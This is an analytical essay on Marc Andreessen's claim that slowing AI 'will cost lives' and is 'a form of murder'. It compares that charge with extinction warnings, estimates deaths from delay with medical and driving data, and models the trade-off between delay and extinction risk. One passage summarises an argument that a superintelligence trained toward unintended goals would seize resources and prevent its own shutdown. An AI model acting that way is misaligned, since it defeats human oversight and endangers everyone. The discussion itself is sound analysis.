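# The claim that slowing AI development kills people, and whether it inflames as much as warnings of AI extinction

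## What the charge says and who makes it

Opponents of limits on artificial intelligence often argue that slowing the technology kills people. They expect AI to speed up medicine and prevent accidents, so they blame the delay for deaths that occur before those gains arrive. The American investor Marc Andreessen went further in October 2023 and called such deaths murder. On the other side, researchers and campaigners warn that AI far more capable than humans could kill everyone, and some of them call the people who build it murderers.

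Andreessen (2023) made the charge in two sentences of *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, an essay of about 5,200 words that he posted on his firm's website on 16 October: "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives ..."

The two sentences end a short passage about saving lives. Andreessen writes that medicine is "in the stone age" compared with what people and machines could do together on new cures, and that AI can fix "scores of common causes of death". His examples are car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire. He gives no figures or dates, and he provides a reading list at the end "in lieu of detailed endnotes and citations". He doesn't argue for the word "murder" before moving on to productivity and wages.

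Seven sections later, Andreessen opens a part headed "The Enemy" with a disclaimer: "Our enemies are not bad people – but rather bad ideas." The ideas he names include "existential risk" (the danger that humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects), "sustainability", "tech ethics" and "risk management". He calls the Precautionary Principle, roughly the rule that a new technology needs evidence of safety before people use it widely, "deeply immoral". But a little later he also attributes a motive to people, tying deceleration to a "nihilistic wish, so trendy among our elites", for "more suffering and death". Elsewhere he is more condescending than hostile, describing people who hold the bad ideas as "captured" and saying techno-optimists should help them out of "their self-imposed labyrinth of pain".

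Ideas cannot commit murder, so a reader who takes the earlier sentence literally has to decide who the murderer is. It could be a legislator who votes for a licensing law, a campaigner who asked for one, or the head of a laboratory who holds a model back for another month of tests. "Any deceleration" includes even the shortest delay. Andreessen also doesn't specify which AI he means, which matters because halting the largest general-purpose models and halting software that reads X-rays would deprive different people of different benefits.

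Andreessen helped write Mosaic, one of the first web browsers, as a student in Illinois in 1993, and later co-founded Netscape. In 2009 he and Ben Horowitz started the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which invests in technology and cryptocurrency companies. In 2023 it led funding rounds for the AI developers Character.AI and Mistral, so he had a financial stake in how fast AI develops. 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation “Is a Form of Murder”* makes this point, arguing that leading venture capitalists stand to gain most if markets alone decide how society uses the technology. His financial interest is a reason to want the numbers he left out, but it doesn't make his claim false.

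The manifesto appeared during a dispute over a pause, meaning a deliberate halt or slowdown in developing the most capable general AI systems. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, had published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The letter expressly excluded other AI development. In June Andreessen published a 7,000-word essay against "doomers", as Gordon (2023) reported in *‘Don’t let the thought police suppress A.I.,’ argues Marc Andreessen*. By October the dispute had reached the US Senate. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) reported that Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, was listening to Andreessen, who was due at Schumer's AI forum on 24 October.

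### Accelerationists and safety advocates

Accelerationists want people to develop AI as fast as possible. The most visible of them call their movement effective accelerationism, or "e/acc", a play on effective altruism, the philanthropic movement that has put money and people into AI safety. E/acc grew out of pseudonymous Twitter accounts in 2022. Its adherents generally think the risk of extinction from AI is negligible, and they trust competing companies more than regulators to handle whatever risk there is. Andreessen added "e/acc" to his Twitter name, and his manifesto's list of "patron saints" begins with two of the movement's founding accounts, @BasedBeffJezos (Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who used to work at Google) and @bayeslord. Two years later, Fortune (2025) still placed Andreessen close to the centre of the accelerationist camp.

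People can favor faster AI development and still dislike how accelerationists promote it. The essayist Peter Clarke would side with the accelerationists over the doomers "every time". But in *Why E/Acc Feels Psychopathic*, Clarke finds their enthusiasm off-putting because technology this powerful will cause many deaths even if things go well, and accelerationists seldom admit it.

Safety advocates, whom opponents call "doomers" or "decels", campaign for limits on AI development because of its dangers. Some are academics who want mandatory testing, and others belong to protest groups such as PauseAI and Stop AI. Both groups condemned the attempted firebombing of OpenAI chief Sam Altman's home in April 2026, as Goldman reported in *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026).

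Their best-known warning is the title of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "It" is superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task. Their argument starts from how companies build modern AI. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until the system's outputs score well, rather than writing down its goals. Whatever drives the system is a by-product that nobody chose and nobody can yet reliably identify, so it can score well in training while pursuing something its makers never intended. If it is also much smarter than they are, Yudkowsky and Soares argue, it will have reason to take resources that people need to live and to stop anyone from switching it off, and it will be able to do both. They want governments to prevent this by treaty. Many safety advocates are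 less certain, and hold only that superintelligence *may* kill everyone.

### Two predictions and two accusations

Four separate claims are in play here, and people on both sides run them together.

| | Against slowing AI | Against building superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| **Prediction** | Delay argument: slower AI progress means later cures and so more deaths | Extinction warning: building superintelligence may kill everyone |
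| **Accusation** | Murder charge: people who slow AI are killers | Murder charge against AI builders: people who build it are killers |

Andreessen makes the delay argument in his first sentence, that slowing AI will lead to deaths, and the murder charge in his second.

A prediction is a claim about what will happen, and evidence bears on it. Someone who doubts the delay argument can ask which diseases, how many years sooner and how many patients. An accusation requires the prediction to be true, and also requires that particular people caused the deaths, that they knew or should have known, and that they had no good enough reason. So a person can accept either prediction completely and still reject the accusation that goes with it. For example, a regulator might believe that a two-year pause would cause deaths, but order one anyway because they believe it lowers the chance of everyone dying.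 The regulator has accepted the delay argument, but whether the order was right is a further question. Even if it was wrong, "murder" is an odd name for it.

Both predictions have defenders who accuse nobody. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, the economics writer Matthew Barnett (2026) argues that faster AI development would benefit billions of people alive today through faster medical developments, greater prosperity and a wider choice of products. His argument does not depend on blaming anyone. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, distinguished the extinction warning from an accusation in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, written in April 2026 after the attack on Altman's home. He wrote that people who believe that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence should say so as "Cause and effect", without moral blame. He held this to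 be "importantly different" from calling everyone who tries to build it a mass murderer.

Mowshowitz shares the worry about AI and was addressing people on his own side. He asked them to stop using the words "murderers" and "evil", and especially "mass murderer" and "child murderer", even where they think the words are accurate. So a minority of safety advocates do accuse AI builders of murder. Others stop short of that. In *A plea for having the courage to morally stigmatize the people working*, an online forum post on artificial general intelligence, one contributor wants advocates to speak openly of the "evils" of the "flesh-and-blood people" who lead, staff, fund and defend the AI industry. This is a sweeping accusation against individuals, but it doesn't use the word "murder".

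The useful comparisons are within the rows of the table, between the delay argument and the extinction warning as predictions, and between the two murder charges as accusations. Comparing claims from different rows gives a false result in either direction. Comparing Andreessen's "form of murder" with the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book makes his side seem to be slandering its opponents while the other side is forecasting. Comparing Barnett's list of benefits with a protester's shout of "child murderer" gives the opposite impression.

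Predictions that AI will cause extinction and predictions that delaying it will cost lives both seem to imply an accusation. If superintelligence will kill everyone, and a few well-known companies are trying to build it, a listener can easily work out who is to blame. The same is true if a pause will kill millions of patients, since the listener can find out who is lobbying for one. Because listeners can draw this inference in both cases, it gives no reason to treat one side's prediction as an accusation and the other's as just a prediction.

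### The delay argument before 2023

Some of the people now best known for warning about AI made the delay argument long before Andreessen did. Yudkowsky was a teenager when he first put "Staring into the Singularity" online in 1996. In it he declared that he had had enough of 150,000 people dying every day, and he looked to smarter-than-human intelligence to end this as soon as possible. In 2000 he helped found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) to create such an intelligence. Within a few years he had concluded that a superintelligence would not be kind by default, and the institute turned to the problem of making one safe. He still regarded death from age and disease as a horror, but he had come to believe that a botched superintelligence would kill everyone instead of saving those 150,000 people a day.

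The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to make AI risk a respectable subject, wrote what is probably the most moving account of the harm done by delay. In "The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant", published in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* in 2005, a dragon demands thousands of people every day. This has gone on for so long that people have built railways to deliver the victims and developed philosophies to justify the practice. When engineers propose a missile that could pierce the dragon's scales, officials hesitate and moralists object that a finite life is a blessing. The missile works, but the king's joy turns to regret because his people could have started years earlier and saved millions of lives.

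In Bostrom's fable, the dragon stands for ageing and the missile for medical research. AI does not appear in it. Bostrom wants the reader to be angry with the complacent officials and moralists, but he is careful to make the dragon the killer, so a reader could fully accept the moral without calling anyone a murderer.

Bostrom had already weighed speed against safety in "Astronomical Waste" (2003). He granted that every delay in developing advanced technology means an enormous loss of lives, but argued that lowering the risk of extinction matters far more, because extinction would also prevent all later lives. In a 2026 paper, he returned to the question and weighed deaths from delay against the risk to people now alive.

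Yudkowsky began with concern for the patients and later changed his mind about the danger, and Bostrom wrote the dragon fable two years after he had ranked safety above speed. This history is evidence against the idea that safety advocates want a slowdown because they never noticed the patients. Little of the manifesto's passage was new in 2023. The delay argument was decades old, and people had already called delay killing in disputes over drug approval and genetically modified crops. Andreessen made the same accusation against those who would slow AI.

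### Reception and later use

Reporters noticed the murder sentence at once and had to decide whom it was about. Fortune (2023) quoted it in a news report on the day of publication. Axios took Andreessen to mean any pause on AI development that limits preventable deaths, while 404 Media put "AI regulation" in its headline. The headline of TechSpot's *Marc Andreessen publishes manifesto* identified "slowing down AI development" as the murder, and the story contrasted the charge with calls for tighter rules that even Altman and Elon Musk had partly endorsed. These are all fair readings of "any deceleration". They also tied the charge to policies that identifiable people were asking for that autumn, which Andreessen had not done.

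Critics mostly attacked other parts of the essay. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) quoted the lines on cures and car crashes with approval. It argued that Andreessen would have made a powerful case that slowing innovation is riskier than innovation if he had stopped there. It faulted him for the list of enemies and did not mention murder. It also noted that he sat on the board of Meta, which employs a large workforce on "trust and safety", one of the listed enemies.

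A second, more hostile piece in Fortune (2023) raised the most direct objection to the charge. It asked whether anyone was seriously calling for a deceleration of AI in science and medicine, and the open letter's signatories were not. An accelerationist can answer that general models and medical gains are hard to separate, because progress in the models contributes to the gains, and the AI of 2026 has made that answer stronger. But Andreessen didn't give it, and without it his charge of murder is aimed at a policy that hardly anyone had proposed.

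Others praised the manifesto, including Tobias Lütke of Shopify and Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. The statistician Nate Silver agreed with 84 percent of its hundred or so statements but disagreed with Andreessen about acceleration where extinction is at stake. Some sympathetic readers thought complaints about missing nuance and sources were irrelevant, because a manifesto is meant to rally people to one side. That is a reasonable defence of the style but a weaker defence of an accusation of murder, which people normally expect a writer to back up in any genre.

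Andreessen has not withdrawn the charge. On 1 January 2026 his firm reissued a podcast episode in which Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) discuss the manifesto, and linked to the full text. Later that year TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Netscape founder Marc Andreessen* repeated the two sentences and presented them as "a full-throated defense of the AI buildout", the enormous spending on data centres and chips. In 2023 the dispute had been about a six-month pause in training.

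His newer attacks on safety advocates accuse them of fraud instead. When the writer Aella advertised a residency for people who make videos about the dangers of AI, Andreessen called the core of AI doomerism a "Berkeley lifestyle grift fueled by unaccountable dark money", in a post that Clarke reproduces. He said the young people further from that core "believe the propaganda and ruin their lives". Verdon called the same project "evil" and predicted mass anxiety "more dangerous than the AI products themselves". Neither man used the word murder or mentioned delayed cures.

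The evidence that other people make the murder charge is weaker. Mowshowitz writes that accelerationists have at times threatened or called for violence against opponents of AI, reasoning that AI can cure disease, so anyone who delays it is a murderer. "The rhetoric is the same all around," he adds. His account deserves some weight because he follows accelerationist talk closely and tries elsewhere in the essay to be fair to people he disagrees with. But he quotes nobody to support this claim, though he quotes many accelerationists on other points, and his account doesn't establish how common the charge is.

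The 2023 sentence calling any deceleration of AI a form of murder would now cover heads of companies that build AI, as well as some of their staff. In July 2026 workers at leading AI companies called for a slowdown, according to CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development*. In September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported this alongside the departure of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, who accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for slowing AI development under industry regulation in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", and Altman and Musk responded favourably. Karpf (2026), in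 *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubted that Amodei was the right person to set the pace, given that Anthropic was winning the race.

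## Counting the deaths that delay would cause

To estimate whether a slowdown like the one Amodei proposed would cause deaths, and how many, we need a calculation that Andreessen left out of his manifesto. It compares what would happen with the delay to what would happen without it. This requires estimates of how many people die each year, what share of those deaths the delayed AI would have prevented, how soon it would have reached patients or roads, and how much later it would reach them because of the delay.

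The number of deaths is the easy part. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, gives a figure of 170,000 a day, which comes to about 62 million a year. A one-year pause would cost all 62 million lives only if AI had been about to abolish death on the day the pause began. For anything less, a rough estimate is:

*extra deaths = deaths per year × share the AI would have prevented × years by which it arrives late*

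The table applies this to a one-year pause. In the middle column, the pause delays the treatment by a full year. In the right-hand column, it delays the treatment by only three months, which can happen when something other than AI limits how soon the treatment arrives.

| Share of all deaths the AI would have prevented | Treatment arrives a year late | Treatment arrives three months late |
|---|---|---|
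| All | 62 million | 15.5 million |
| 10 percent | 6.2 million | 1.6 million |
| 1 percent | 620,000 | 155,000 |

Preventing one percent of all deaths is a lot to ask of a single technology. Breast cancer kills about 0.7 million women a year, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, an article on AI in breast imaging, so an AI that prevented one percent of deaths would save nearly as many lives as ending breast cancer. Road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year worldwide, or two percent of the total. Still, 620,000 deaths would be terrible, and showing that the top row of the table is absurd doesn't answer the bottom row.

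Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence would cure all diseases and reverse ageing, so that everyone's risk of death would fall to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which is under 0.1 percent a year. With a little over eight billion people in the world, about 6 million would still die each year, so AI would prevent about 90 percent of current deaths.

The formula also treats all deaths alike. It counts saving an 85-year-old from cancer the same as saving a child, even if the patient dies of a stroke at 87. If AI cures diseases one at a time, old people who die because of a delay will often lose a few years of life each. If it ends ageing, as Bostrom imagines, each person who dies during the delay could lose centuries. He therefore uses life expectancy instead of a count of deaths.

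### How clinical trials change the total

New drugs have to pass trials in people before doctors can give them to many patients. These trials postpone the deaths that a pause in AI development would cause, but they don't reduce the number. Suppose AI would have found a treatment in 2030 and trials take eight years, so patients would get it in 2038. A pause that delays the discovery until 2031 makes them wait until 2039. The deaths from the delay then occur in 2038, mostly among people who were healthy during the pause.

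Gradual adoption doesn't reduce the total either. If a treatment takes ten years to spread and a pause moves the whole process back by one year, the additional deaths eventually equal the number the treatment would prevent in one year at its final level of use. But a long wait gives other researchers more time to find a different treatment, and any deaths that their treatment would have prevented no longer count against the pause.

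The total does fall if the number of trials is limited, as well as their speed. Hospitals can enrol only so many patients, and companies can pay for only so many trials. If there are already more promising molecules than anyone can test, another year of ideas from AI mostly makes the queue longer. A one-year pause might then delay treatments by three months, as in the right-hand column, or less.

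Bostrom, who is generally sympathetic to fast AI development, doubts that AI just short of superintelligence would lower death rates quickly. He points out that many new treatments need extensive trials and then time to reach enough of the world's patients.

An accelerationist can fairly reply that about nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, so if AI could double the success rate by choosing better candidates, the same hospitals and budgets would produce twice as many treatments. Trials can also be shortened. Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within days in January 2020, and American regulators authorised it that December. Nearly all of that time went on testing and manufacturing, so designing the vaccine faster would have saved very little. But the whole process took far less than eight years because governments had decided to hurry.

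### Breast screening, self-driving cars and new drugs

Researchers have already measured a benefit from AI in some medical work. The best evidence comes from the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial in Sweden, whose full results Gommers and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in January 2026. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two ways of reading their breast scans. In the standard group, two radiologists read every scan. In the other group, software first rated each scan for risk. As *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes, one radiologist then read the low- and intermediate-risk scans and two read the high-risk ones, aided by the software's findings.

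Radiologists using the software detected 80.5 percent of cancers at screening, against 73.8 percent for pairs of radiologists without it, and they raised no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings, which tend to be more dangerous, were 12 percent less common in the AI group, but the difference could be due to chance. Interim results also showed a 44 percent cut in the radiologists' reading workload. Among the first 80,033 women, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, screening found 6.1 cancers per thousand with AI and 5.1 without.

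These researchers measured detection, not deaths. The extra cancer found per thousand women might have killed the patient, been caught in time at the next screening, or never harmed her. Screening reduces deaths from breast cancer, so better screening probably saves some lives, but nobody can yet estimate how many from this trial. Even if AI cut breast cancer deaths by a tenth worldwide, including in countries with no screening programme, a year's delay would cause about 70,000 deaths, roughly 0.1% of all deaths.

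The benefit also depends on how clinics use the software. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, researchers ran an AI system on past scans from five screening services. It found 9.33 cancers per thousand women, compared with 7.54 for the first radiologist. But it would also have called back more women for further tests, 6.5 percent compared with 5.5 percent.

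Researchers have tried to count directly the deaths that delaying self-driving cars would cause. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) summarises "The Enemy of Good", a report in which Nidhi Kalra and David Groves modelled 500 possible futures for American roads. In one, people can buy self-driving cars in 2020 that are 10 percent safer than the average human driver. The cars learn from the miles they drive, become about 90 percent safer by 2035, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In another, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. Drivers then switch to them faster, but the cars save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

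A 20-year delay makes a difference of 520,000 lives, or about 26,000 a year. Earlier introduction saved more lives over the long run in all 500 futures. This is the best version of the delay argument because Kalra and Groves say which technology they mean, how good it is, how fast people adopt it and what happens if any of those numbers change. They also don't accuse anyone of murder. Kalra thought the right policy lay between the two scenarios, because a public backlash after one bad crash could halt the industry and lead to more deaths than waiting would.

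But nobody could buy such a car in 2020. Engineers hadn't built one that could drive itself wherever its owner wanted to go, and relaxing the rules would not have changed that. A critic who used RAND's first scenario to blame regulators for lost lives would have been blaming them for withholding a product that didn't exist. Estimates of the deaths a pause on AI would cause have the same problem, because they depend on an assumption about when the technology would otherwise have worked.

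Later crash data supports the claim that the cars are safer, at least where they operate. Kusano and colleagues (2025), in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, compared human drivers with Waymo's driverless taxis over 56.7 million miles in the cities the taxis serve. The taxis had significantly fewer crashes that caused injuries, and 96 percent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections. The researchers work for Waymo, which is a reason for some caution, although they took the data on the taxis' crashes from reports that the company must file with federal regulators. They couldn't conclude much about deaths, because Americans suffer roughly one road death for every 80 million miles of driving, so human drivers might well have covered the same distance without killing anyone.

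The evidence on drugs is thinner, but it matters more because most people die of disease. Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Nature Medicine*, tested rentosertib, a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs and often kills within a few years. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the target protein and design the molecule. Seventy-one patients in China took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. The amount of air patients could forcibly breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by an average of 20 on placebo. The result is promising, but each group had fewer than 20 patients, and the trial mainly tested safety.

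Insilico took about 18 months to go from a target to a candidate molecule. Tests in people had taken more than three years by the time the results appeared, and larger trials were still to come.

Other AI-assisted drugs have had mixed results. In May 2025 the company Recursion dropped REC-994, its treatment for a disorder of blood vessels in the brain, after early signs of benefit did not hold up in longer follow-up. In December 2025 Takeda reported that zasocitinib, which chemists had found with the help of computer simulation, beat a placebo in two large final-stage trials. That is a success, but the drug treats psoriasis, which is rarely fatal.

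In an earlier count by Jayatunga and colleagues (2024), in *Drug Discovery Today*, molecules discovered with AI passed phase 1 trials, which test safety, 80 to 90 percent of the time, well above the industry's usual rate. In phase 2, where companies first learn whether a drug works, about 40 percent succeeded, which is close to the usual rate, though only about ten drugs had got that far. If AI is going to relieve the shortage of trial capacity by choosing more drugs that work, the phase 2 success rate has to rise, and in these figures it had not.

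### What a pause would stop

A pause can cause deaths by withholding an AI system only if it stops or delays a system that would have saved lives. The Swedish screening software is a single-purpose image classifier. The pause proposed in the 2023 open letter would not have affected it, since laboratories could have kept developing and refining existing systems, as Fortune (2023) reported. Later proposals are worded differently, in ways that considerably affect the count.

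PauseAI (2025) asks for a temporary pause on training "the most powerful general AI systems" until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. The word "general" excludes software that reads medical scans, and most systems that drive cars or design drugs.

The superintelligence statement of October 2025, published by the Future of Life Institute, has an even narrower target. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Its early signatories ranged from the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton to the broadcaster Steve Bannon, according to Hardin (2026). The statement contains no exemption for medicine, but the ban would not cover a medical system that falls short of superintelligence.

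The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, is much broader. It would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reported that the pause would cover systems that took 10^25 or more operations to train. The pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules.

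That threshold is high enough to exempt most specialised medical AI. The largest version of ESM3, a protein-design model described in *Science* in 2025, took about 10^24 operations to train, a tenth of the limit. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about possible "medical breakthroughs", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

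The permanent ban is the greater threat to medical AI, because it doesn't depend on size. It would also outlaw any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which Roll Call says includes the capacity to "uplift" the design of biological weapons. A tool that helps biologists design useful proteins or viruses might have that capacity. In 2025, for example, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford used a specialised genome model to design viruses that kill bacteria, which could one day help patients with drug-resistant infections. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, cites the use of AI to create new viruses as evidence of a danger. Sanders and Casar's short summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, lists no exception for medical research.

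The bill might even outlaw general models that people already use. Another trait it lists is the ability to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it, and nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with that ability. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the sponsors themselves said today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". Reason is a libertarian magazine that dislikes the bill, but its argument here is strong because the premise comes from the sponsors.

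Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long called for AI regulation, also thinks the sponsors went too far. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), he opposed the permanent ban but was open to a temporary pause, perhaps one lasting several years.

The share of deaths to attribute to a pause depends on what the pause stops. If it stops only the training of new models, scientists keep the ones they have, and patients lose whatever the next models would have added. If the law also takes away existing models, patients lose the help those models give now as well. An estimate that attributes the loss of all AI's future medical benefits to a one-year halt in training is far too high.

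Sanders has also proposed a less targeted pause. His *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), introduced in March, would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes laws to protect the public from AI. The same data centre can run chatbots and simulate proteins, so a limit on building them would restrict medical research along with everything else. The delay argument has more force against this bill than against PauseAI's proposal, even though the bill doesn't ban any AI systems.

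The length of the delay is harder to estimate than its scope. PauseAI, the superintelligence statement and the September bill all set conditions for ending a halt, but none sets a date. If delay caused ten percent of deaths, each further year that patients wait would add another 6.2 million, so an accelerationist can fairly ask what happens if scientists never reach a consensus or the new department takes a decade to write its rules. But if only one country paused, laboratories elsewhere could still develop treatments and sell them there, which would shorten the wait. These deaths are hypothetical for now. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reported that the September bill is unlikely to pass Congress.

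### Whether medicine now depends on general models

Accelerationists can point out that even a pause that doesn't restrict any medical products could slow the people who develop new ones. Scientists and the engineers who build specialised medical systems use general models to read the literature, write software, analyse data and plan experiments.

There is evidence that general-purpose AI models can help find treatments. *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis et al., 2025) describes a team of AI agents that Google built on Gemini, its general-purpose model. Researchers asked the agents which existing drugs might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer, and some of the suggestions stopped cancer cells from growing in the laboratory. Finding a new use for an old drug can save years, because doctors already know a lot about its safety. General models have improved greatly since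 then, so they are probably at least as useful to biologists now.

The direct evidence of benefit to patients still comes mostly from specialised systems. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, found the strongest evidence in breast screening and colonoscopy, where software picks out suspicious features in images. Drugs that work on cells in a dish usually fail in people, so the leukaemia result is still far from saving a life. If training were paused, researchers could still use the Gemini model that produced that result.

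None of this rules out a large effect. General models might double the pace of medical research within a few years, and the results would take several more years to appear in death statistics. Someone who waits for those statistics before taking the delay argument seriously would learn of any loss only after it had happened. This lag is a reason to give the possibility some weight, but neither the lag nor the trials and crash records so far justify an estimate of millions of deaths a year.

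The largest figures depend on superintelligence, which the 2025 statement and the September bill would prohibit outright. If it worked as Bostrom hopes, each year of delay would cause more than 50 million deaths. No clinical trial has tested that prediction, because nobody has built the system. The extinction warning is also a forecast about a system that doesn't exist, so anyone who rejects one forecast for lack of direct evidence should be wary of the other. Both forecasts also assume an extraordinarily capable AI. An AI would need to be that capable to work out how to stop ageing and get the treatment to eight billion people within a few years, and Yudkowsky and Soares warn about what such a system could do if its makers failed to control it.

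## Weighing deaths from delay against the risk of extinction

If a superintelligence would end all death at once, each year of delay would result in about 62 million deaths, or 0.75 percent of everyone alive. But a delay also gives researchers time to make the system safer. If a year's work lowers the chance that the system kills everyone by one percentage point, it saves, on average, one percent of everyone alive, or 83 million people. So, counting only people alive today, a one-year delay prevents more deaths than it causes if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points.

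This break-even figure rests on assumptions that favor the delay argument. If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, the figure falls to 0.075 points. It also falls as the risk of extinction rises, because patients who die waiting for a cure lose something only if the launch would have gone well. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 percent. At that level, the break-even figure is roughly 0.38 points, since half the time the launch would have killed those patients anyway.

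Neither prediction alone settles whether to delay AI. Andreessen's claim that any deceleration will lead to deaths leaves out the lives a delay might save. Even a dire extinction warning doesn't show that waiting would reduce the risk. Someone who thinks the risk is 90 percent, and will still be 90 percent after decades of research, may have a reason to stop AI development permanently but no reason to delay it.

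### Launching now or never

Bostrom, who counts years of life, assumes that people alive today have 40 left on average. At the death rate he expects after a successful launch, about 0.07 percent a year, they would have 1,400. He starts with a choice between launching at once and never launching. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

*(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40*

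This holds for any *x* below 97 percent. At 97 percent, each person has a 3 percent chance of living 1,400 years, an average of 42 years, which is slightly more than 40.

The limit depends on how much life a success would add. If AI gave people only 20 more years, the left side would be (1 − x) × 60 and the limit would drop to 33 percent. If life after the launch were also twice as good, so that each year counted double, the limit would rise to 67 percent.

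Critics of AI development often compare it to Russian roulette. Bostrom prefers to compare it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. Everyone eventually dies, so the comparison fits over a long enough period, but most people with 40 years left would refuse surgery that gave them a 3 percent chance of survival. Bostrom concedes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. He therefore counts each added year as worth a little less than the one before, using a rate that health economists have estimated from people's choices. Here, that adjustment only lowers the 97 percent limit to about 93 percent.

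Discounting, which gives a year of life less weight the further off it is, matters much more. At 3 percent a year, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth as much as a year now, and the centuries after that count for almost nothing. The 1,400-year life then has the weight of about 33 undiscounted years, and the 40-year life has the weight of 18. This lowers the limit from 97 percent to 44 percent. At 5 percent a year, the limit is 32 percent. The 97 percent limit therefore depends on people caring about the year 2900 as much as about next year, which few do, though perhaps they should.

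The economist Charles Jones found a similar sensitivity in "The A.I. Dilemma" (2024). In his model, AI makes people richer, but each year of using it carries a fixed chance of extinction, and society chooses how long to run it before stopping and living on the gains. In one example, AI raises growth to 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent annual risk. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, the best choice is to run AI for about 40 years, which makes people more than 50 times richer if they survive and carries about a one in three chance of extinction. If extra income loses its value somewhat faster, the best choice is to stop after four or five years, with a cumulative risk of about 4 percent.

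People who are already comfortable gain little from more income, but they lose everything if they die. When Jones also assumes that AI will lengthen lives, the extinction risk worth accepting rises steeply. So someone who expects AI mainly to raise incomes should accept far less of that risk than someone who expects it to cure ageing, even if they agree about everything else.

### How long to wait

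Almost everyone in the dispute can consider delaying superintelligence, rather than having to choose between building it now and never building it. The pause proposals set conditions for resuming development, and Bostrom notes that even Yudkowsky and Soares seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. He therefore uses his main model to work out how long to wait.

Let *m0* be the yearly death rate before launch and *m1* the rate after a successful one. Let *p* be the current chance that a launch kills everyone, and let safety research shrink that chance at a relative rate of *k* a year. A short wait has two benefits: the risk falls by *k × p*, and people live through the waiting time itself, which is worth *m1* when a full life after launch counts as one. The cost is that a share *m0* of people die, each of whom had a chance of *1 − p* of surviving a launch. Setting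 the benefits equal to the cost shows that waiting pays until the risk has fallen to

*(m0 − m1) / (m0 + k)*

Bostrom's appendix gives the best waiting time, and the risk at that moment is exactly this fraction.

If the starting risk is Irving's 50 percent and research removes a fifth of the remaining risk each year, *k* is about 0.223. Bostrom sets *m0* at 1/40, or 0.025, and *m1* at 1/1,400, or about 0.0007. With these values, waiting is worthwhile until the risk falls to 9.8 percent. The risk is 40 percent after one year, 32 percent after two, and 9.8 percent after 7.3. About 17 percent of people die in the meantime, but the share who can expect to reach the long life still rises from 50 percent to 75 percent.

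The table keeps the starting risk at 50 percent and varies the speed of safety research.

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Risk at which to stop waiting | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 69 percent | None |
| 5 percent | 32 percent | 8.8 years |
| 10 percent | 19 percent | 9.4 years |
| 20 percent | 9.8 percent | 7.3 years |
| 50 percent | 3.4 percent | 3.9 years |
| 90 percent | 1.0 percent | 1.7 years |

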